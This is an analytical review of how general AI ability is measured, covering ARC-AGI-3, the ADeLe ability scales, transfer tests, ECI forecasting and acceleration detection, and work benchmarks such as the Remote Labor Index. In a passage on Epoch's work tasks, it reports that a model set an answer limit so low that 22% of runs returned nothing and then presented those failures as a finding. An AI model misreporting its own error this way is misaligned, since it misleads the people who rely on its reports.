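The models' efficiency depends on which resource is measured. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. ARC Prize notes that most of the players' pay is for their time, and that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity.

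### Transfer, targeted training or a narrow test?

Targeted training probably raised scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI a good deal. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits. During testing, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go well beyond showing a model the public puzzles, by having it invent similar ones, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle would be close to something the model had practised.

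The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not. The colours prove that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but not how much this raised its score. However, Faisal notes that a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A model this small is unlikely to have much general ability, which suggests that narrow skill can solve a substantial part of the test.

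The last two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile with the idea that ARC-AGI-2 measures a general ability to handle new tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored the same on the first version and two points apart on the second, but 70 points apart on the third. Different harnesses may explain some of that gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

The foundation took more precautions with ARC-AGI-3. It published only 25 games, which are easier than the 110 private ones and have few mechanics in common with them. It also tested whether games were too alike by comparing programs that solve them. If two games each need a 1,000-line program, and a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer solves both, the games probably aren't distinct enough.

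GPT-6 Astra appears to have learned the games as it played. It recorded each game's rules in a compact notation of its own. When a different harness let it run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a similar judgement from the ARC Prize team, which attributed Claude Opus 5's earlier jump to stronger reasoning.

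None of this rules out practice on many invented games in the same format, which would prepare a model well for games it had never seen. The foundation knows that such preparation can work unevenly. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

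Even if the transfer is real, the games test a narrow range of tasks. They have fixed rules and fixed goals, and ARC Prize says that a near-perfect score is not proof of artificial general intelligence. Low scores were also a poor guide to power on other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, while its official score on the games was 7.8%. ARC Prize had also expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency, but people lost it within six months.

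ARC-AGI-3 is fairly good evidence that the leading models can learn the rules of small, deterministic worlds they haven't met before, but weak evidence about messier tasks. Its successor, due in early 2027, will test whether models can come up with new ideas. Because each version targets something that current models do badly, low scores at launch partly reflect that choice, and a steep rise afterwards doesn't show that general ability rose as steeply.

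### Predicting success from what a task demands

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues ask whether an examiner can predict which new tasks a model will solve. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 scales that they fixed in advance, including scales for several kinds of reasoning, comprehension, attention and knowledge of different sciences. One scale, volume, represents how long a task would take a person.

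Experts helped write a rubric for each scale. A language model then rates how much of each ability a question demands, from level 0 up to 5 or more. Zhou and colleagues did this for thousands of questions from existing benchmarks and compared the ratings with the results of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMA family and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. Plotting a model's success rate against the demand level on each scale gives its ability profile. If a model's success at quantitative reasoning drops sharply after level 3, it will probably fail a question rated 4 on that scale, even if the question needs very little knowledge.

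A statistical model trained on the ratings and results predicts success on other questions. As in Desai and colleagues' study, accuracy is how often a correct answer received a higher prediction than an incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The ADeLe Team reports accuracies from 0.775 to 0.882, with an average of 0.82, for new questions from tasks the predictor had already seen. For tasks it had never seen, they range from 0.732 to 0.851, with an average of 0.80. Losing only 0.02 or 0.03 on unseen tasks is a good result. A single overall score can't make such predictions, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

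The tasks were new to the predictor, but the AI models may have trained on the same questions or similar ones. The experiment therefore shows that the measurements transfer to new tasks, but not that the models' abilities do.

The ratings can also show which abilities a benchmark requires. For each of 14 benchmarks, the abilities its makers said it measured overlapped by at most 40% with those the ratings identified. Nine had no overlap, including one named "Reasoning".

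The team prefers scales fixed in advance over factor analysis, because factor analysis cannot detect an ability that all the models have or all of them lack. Such an ability produces no variation in scores. If every model in a sample can read English, reading English will not appear among the factors, however many questions depend on it. The factors can therefore change whenever developers release better models. The team has the same objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes.

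This criticism is sound. The team also argues that finding only one to three abilities is inconsistent with the models' very uneven performance. That is less convincing, because a few factors can account for most of the variation and still leave large differences on particular tasks.

ADeLe uses a language model to rate the questions. This model never sees the other models' answers, which prevents the most obvious circularity, but its ratings may still reflect what language models find hard, and it may misjudge a question that it can't solve. The team concedes that the initial choice of scales matters little, as long as someone fits a predictive model afterwards. If quite different scales would predict about equally well, accurate predictions are poor evidence that these 18 abilities exist. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the team is calling for a new version.

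The original scales also did not guarantee that level 3 in one ability was as demanding as level 3 in another. Romero and colleagues designed their world-population scale to correct this. On that scale, current models ranked higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. But the scale relies on a language model's estimates of human results, which adds a second layer of machine judgement.

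### What a convincing transfer test needs

A system may score lower on new tasks because they are unfamiliar or just because they are harder. Suppose a system that has practised one set of tasks scores 90% on that set and 50% on a second. Training another copy on the second set instead can separate the two explanations. Suppose that copy scores 80% on the second set and 60% on the first. The second set is then 10 points harder, both for a system that has practised it and for one that hasn't. So difficulty accounts for 10 points of the first copy's 40-point drop, and lack of practice accounts for the other 30.

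Comparison with a third copy that had no practice shows how much transferred. If that copy scores 40% on the second set, practising the first set added 10 points there, a quarter of the 40 points that direct practice added.

Besides controlling for difficulty, the examiner needs to know the training history. If the first copy had already practised on the second set, its 50% would partly reflect that practice. The examiner also needs to measure the distance between the sets, because transfer from one card game to another is much less impressive than transfer from card games to logistics. Using several sets at different distances could show how quickly the benefit of practice fades. The g-index and the foundation's program-length rule can both measure distance when short programs can solve the tasks, but neither would work for running a business.

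*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) comes closest to such a test. A learner works through 200 puzzles based on 25 ARC-AGI-1 rules, and each rule comes back eight times with new grids. The learner gets one penalty point for every wrong answer and every worked example it requests, and 16 points for a puzzle it never solves. Lenton and colleagues then freeze the learner and test it on fresh puzzles, some with the 25 practised rules and some with 100 unpractised ones. They compare its penalty points with the same learner's when its memory is wiped before every puzzle. If the learner averages 10 points with its memory wiped and 7.1 after practice, practice has reduced its penalty by 29%.

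| What the learner keeps | Model | Saved on practised rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | −2% |
| A program for each rule | GLM-5.3 Flash | 81% | 5% |
| Notes, with expert guidance | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% |
| Changes to its own parameters | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

Only the last figure in the right-hand column is clearly above zero. Stored programs work extremely well on practised rules and are almost useless on others, so someone who tested only practised rules would have ranked the learner with stored programs above the one that changes its own parameters. Qwen3.5-9B improved on new rules, but it learned by imitating GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model that had expert guidance to read, so part of its gain is skill copied from that model.

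The comparison with a wiped learner controls for difficulty and for much of the knowledge and skill the model started with. It can't show whether earlier training on ARC-AGI puzzles, which have been public since 2019, made the practice more effective. The puzzles with new rules are also still ARC-AGI puzzles, so they are similar to the old ones, though nobody has measured how similar. Researchers could fix the first problem by training models from scratch on data they control, but they could afford this only for small models, which may transfer less well than large ones. For frontier models, only the developers have the training records needed for such a test.

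## How have the measures been used, and do they predict results outside the tests?

Forecasters use general measures of ability to estimate how fast AI is improving, and AI companies use them to look for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Both uses make sense only if a score built from benchmarks indicates something beyond those benchmarks.

### Forecasting with a straight line

Ho and colleagues estimated that the ability of models that held the record at release had risen by 0.55 units a year on the ECI's original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). The rate hardly depended on the choice of benchmarks, with a median of 0.54 across a hundred fits that each left out a random selection of them. Extending the trend by three years, they projected an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they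 converted into a time horizon of 17 weeks.

They also checked how well such a forecast would have worked in the past. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's results. They deliberately chose a difficult date, because the first reasoning models were just appearing and every later record-holder was a reasoning model.

We can now compare the original forecast of 0.55 units a year with a year of results, although the published index uses different units. On that index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The 20-point gap equals 0.84 original units for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 for the October version, so the forecast was for a rise of about 13 or 16 points a year. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the forecast for November 2026 was between 166 and 170. The record that month was 174, set by Claude Fable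 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, which is a rise of about 19 points a year since GPT-5.

The forecast was too low again, but by how much is uncertain because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which shifts the scores of existing models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, while the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 169. This three-point difference is about as large as the gap between the top of the forecast range and the result.

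Ho and colleagues also used the index to estimate algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of a given ability. They assumed that

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

where *C* is ability, *F* is the number of operations used in training, and *b* stands for the quality of the training methods. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168, so doubling the computing power adds about 0.12 units of ability. Among record-holders, *b* rose by about 0.30 a year. Developers could therefore reach the same ability each year with a factor of exp(0.30/0.168), or about six, less computing power.

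Because *k* is inside an exponential, small errors in it have large effects. Estimates based on LLaMA 2 give a factor of about 4, those based on LLaMA 3.1 give about 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. Comparing individual models is even riskier. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If progress continued at that rate every month, the training computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

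### Would the index reveal an acceleration?

If AI systems take over much of AI research, progress might suddenly speed up. To check whether the index would detect this, Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data, for which they knew the true rate of progress. In a typical simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years. Their ability rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of 30 benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks.

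Ho and colleagues fitted the index to the invented scores without using the true abilities. They then fitted two connected straight lines to the record-holders and let the computer choose where the lines met. The method flagged an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did, and eight times as much noise made detection take about four times as long.

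The method also raised false alarms in simulations with no acceleration, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If we initially think there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method detects every real acceleration, an alarm raises that chance to only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38), or 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide when to investigate further, which seems right.

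The real false-alarm rate could be higher still, because the invented scores follow the same formula that the index assumes, while real benchmarks can change in kind, as they did in 2024 with the shift towards reasoning. When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real data, it placed a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2. Extending the faster line would have forecast a record of about 170 to 175 for November 2026, which is closer to the actual 174 than the original forecast was. This is some evidence that the break was real, or at least that its cause lasted.

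### Use in safety decisions

OpenAI classifies its models by the level of risk their abilities might create, and applies stronger safeguards at higher levels. GPT-6.2 Astra, covered in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is the company's first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it.

OpenAI has its own version of the index, the OpenAI ECI, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies how much coding agents are speeding up the company's work, using the OpenAI ECI, lines of code changed and research experiments as measures of research output.

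A general index is only indirect evidence for that purpose, because a faster rise could come from more computing power or more staff as well as from AI assistance. OpenAI therefore also tracks how much its researchers use agents and how they spend their time. A general score can also hide differences in the ability that matters most for the decision. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Lee found that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering, which is much closer to AI research.

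Indexes for a single field avoid part of this problem. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores 160. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so Mantell and Stewart estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind. A government could use such an estimate to judge how long it has before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

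### Measuring whether a method favours some goals

Yudkowsky's measure has a theoretical use in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some researchers hope that people whose AI systems share their values could copy any strategy a rival's AI uses to gain influence, which is called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption fails if the available methods of building AI work better for some goals than for others. For example, a method might be good at raising a company's revenue, which is easy to count, but bad at improving people's lives.

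The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used optimisation power to define precisely how much a method favours some goals over others. He proposed applying the method to each of a range of goals, calculating the resulting system's optimisation power towards that goal, and taking the standard deviation of the results. If a method achieves 20 bits for revenue, 20 for website visits and 5 for wellbeing, the standard deviation is 7.1 bits, and the method favours the first two goals. If it achieves 15 bits for each, the standard deviation is zero.

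The complexity of the goals can distort this figure. Suppose the revenue goal takes 100 bits to describe and the wellbeing goal takes 300, and the baseline makes longer programs less likely. Any program that pursues a goal well has to contain a description of that goal, so a method that is equally good at both might score 1,100 bits for revenue and 1,300 for wellbeing. Subtracting each goal's complexity, as Kosoy's measure does, gives 1,000 bits for both.

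How easy a goal is can also distort the figure. If revenue would very probably have reached its maximum anyway, even a perfect system scores almost nothing on that goal, and the method looks biased against revenue.

### Two models with similar scores but different work

Epoch AI compared its index with how well models did tasks from its own staff's work. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

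In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the requirements they would set for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so the models weren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

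*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that, among newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra was also no better at this work than GPT-6 Astra had been in October, despite scoring higher on the ECI.

Chance could explain part of the 17-point gap. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across 11 tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 7.5 points. Chance alone would then be unlikely to produce a 17-point gap, but the true gap could easily be 5 points or 30.

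The kind of task probably matters too. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Most benchmarks specify the task exactly, so a model with this weakness can still score very well.

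GDPx, another benchmark of work tasks, gives a different order. It comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis and has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they consider it bad at software engineering. The two models may therefore be about equally capable on average, as the ECI indicates, but an employer choosing between them would learn more by trying both on its own tasks.

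### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients have paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. The average project therefore took a professional at least 25 hours and cost about $580. An agent must complete the whole project, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as a professional's.

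The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | ECI | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's own work |
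|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | – | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | about 21% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | – | 65% |

The ECI tracks these automation rates well. The two models with equal ECI scores have about equal automation rates, and the model with the higher score has a higher rate. The size of the gap is also roughly what the ECI's S-shaped curve would predict. GPT-5, at 150 points, completed 1.7% of the projects, according to a comment on Hong and colleagues' article. A curve through that result and the 21% at 169 points predicts 35% at 174 points, while the actual rate was 41.3%. GPT-5's figure comes from only four successful projects, and allowing for chance in that number alone widens the prediction to between 30% and 44%.

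This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it involves only four models and the software that runs the agents also improved over the period, which could have raised the later automation rates independently of the models' general ability. Points on the ECI are also hard to interpret. A gain of five points corresponds to a doubling of the automation rate, and on the same curve a gain of five points near 150 would raise the rate by less than two percentage points.

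Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, and similar benchmarks to go along with practical usefulness. But they argue that high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Although GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations, the economic effects of AI remained muted, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out.

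### From benchmark hours to working hours

Some forecasters convert ECI scores into time horizons and interpret the result as the length of job an AI system can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 41 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

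Part of the gap may come from the choice of an 80% success rate. On METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours if the slope is 0.6, but five minutes if the slope is 0.2. The lower slope would mean that a task's length hardly affects whether the model succeeds, which is plausible in a company where many failures come from unclear requests or missing information. If more than one request in five were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length.

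Even given these explanations, Naam's comparison is a good reason for managers not to use the converted hours to predict how long a model can work unsupervised in their company. It is much weaker evidence against the ECI's ranking of models, because the conversion to hours can be badly wrong even if the ranking is right.

### Four checks

Researchers could learn more from four kinds of check, some of which they have already begun.

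A good measure should predict scores that weren't used to build it, both on new tasks and for later models. Ho and colleagues repeatedly fitted their formula to nine tenths of the scores and predicted the rest, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. This is a fairly easy test, because the fitted scores usually include the same model on other benchmarks and other models on the same benchmark. The ADeLe team took a harder test by predicting results on unseen tasks. Compared with a year of later models, the ECI forecast was right about the direction of change but underestimated its pace. For work outside the tests, the comparison with the Remote Labor Index used a curve drawn after the results came out, so a prediction published in advance would be better evidence.

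**Comparing independent measures.** Two measures that share no data should agree even among models of the same age. The ECI agrees well with time horizons and with C-test ONE, but newer models tend to score higher on all three. If *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between two measures, and *r*<sub>1*t*</sub> and *r*<sub>2*t*</sub> are their correlations with release date, the correlation that remains after removing a steady trend is

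$$r_{12\cdot t}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1t}\,r_{2t}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1t}^2)(1-r_{2t}^2)}}$$

Much of the agreement between the measures could come from time alone. The ECI and C-test ONE correlate at 0.87, but if each also correlated with release date at 0.9, an assumed figure, their correlation after controlling for release date would be only 0.32. Under the same assumption, the correlation between the ECI and the logarithm of time horizon would fall from 0.92 to 0.59.

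Ho and colleagues estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers report their scores and once from benchmarks on which they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference could be due to chance. Developers' attention to particular benchmarks therefore probably doesn't explain most of the rise in the index. The comparison covered only the average level of the scores, so it didn't test whether the two groups of benchmarks rank models of the same age in the same order.

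Giving a system more computing power or training, with everything else unchanged, should usually raise its measured power. MC-AIXI's score on the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient did rise with the number of simulations. The LLaMA models provide similar evidence for the ECI, since estimated ability rises with training computation within each generation, but each generation has only four models. A rise is not enough to validate a measure, because scores on a test of memorised facts would rise too. The experiment also needs a change that should not raise the score, such as training a copy of the system on the test's answers. If this raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in computing power does, the score is a poor measure of general power.

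In a small enough world, a computer can calculate every outcome's baseline probability and therefore its exact score in bits. Researchers have used small worlds to test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient and maximum entropy goal-directedness, but in those experiments the researchers didn't check whether abilities estimated from benchmark results match exact bits of optimisation. That comparison would directly test whether a formula such as the ECI's can separate a system's power from the ease of its tasks.

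### A test with exact bits

Suppose each world has 20 switches, which gives about a million possible settings. The world's rules determine what each setting produces, and a goal ranks the results from worst to best without ties. The baseline is a random setting. A computer can try every setting and calculate each result's score in bits.

The experimenter first needs some agents of known power. One simple kind tries *n* random settings in a simulation of the world and then uses the best. Its average score is almost exactly

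$$\text{OP}(n)=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

bits, whatever the rules and the goal. That is 1.4 bits for one setting, 4.9 for 16, 8.8 for 256 and 12.8 for 4,096.

The experimenter then turns half of the worlds into an ordinary benchmark. Each item has a pass mark, such as the top half of the ranking for an easy item or the top 1 in 65,536 for a hard one. The formula under test receives only the passes and failures. If it works, it should put the four agents in the right order and make the step from 16 settings to 256 about as large as the step from 256 to 4,096, since each is worth four bits.

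The more demanding part involves agents whose power nobody has fixed in advance, such as a planning program, a learning algorithm, and a language model run with several limits on its reasoning. The experimenter estimates their abilities from the benchmark, uses the four simple agents to convert these abilities into bits, and predicts each agent's average score in the other half of the worlds, which have new rules and goals. Another agent has memorised the best settings for the benchmark worlds and chooses at random elsewhere. Any formula that relies on the benchmark results should badly overestimate this agent's score in the new worlds, so including it checks that the test can expose a bad prediction.

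Apart from that agent, the formula would fail if its predictions were typically wrong by more than one bit (a factor of two in probability) after allowing for sampling error. It would also fail if replacing half of the easy items with hard ones changed the order of agents whose exact scores were clearly different, because the ranking would then depend on how easy the tasks were.

Researchers could test Hubinger's definition in the same worlds. The simple agents are built to be equally good at every goal, so the standard deviation of their performance across goals should be close to zero after enough attempts. A planning program might do well on goals that depend on a few switches and badly on goals that depend on all 20, and the standard deviation would measure how much its performance varies.

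Failure in these worlds would be more informative than success. If the ECI can't recover an agent's power when the experimenter knows the goal, the baseline and the difficulty of every task, it is unlikely to do so with real benchmarks. Success wouldn't prove that the ECI measures power in business or science, where the baseline is unknown and there are too many possible outcomes to list.
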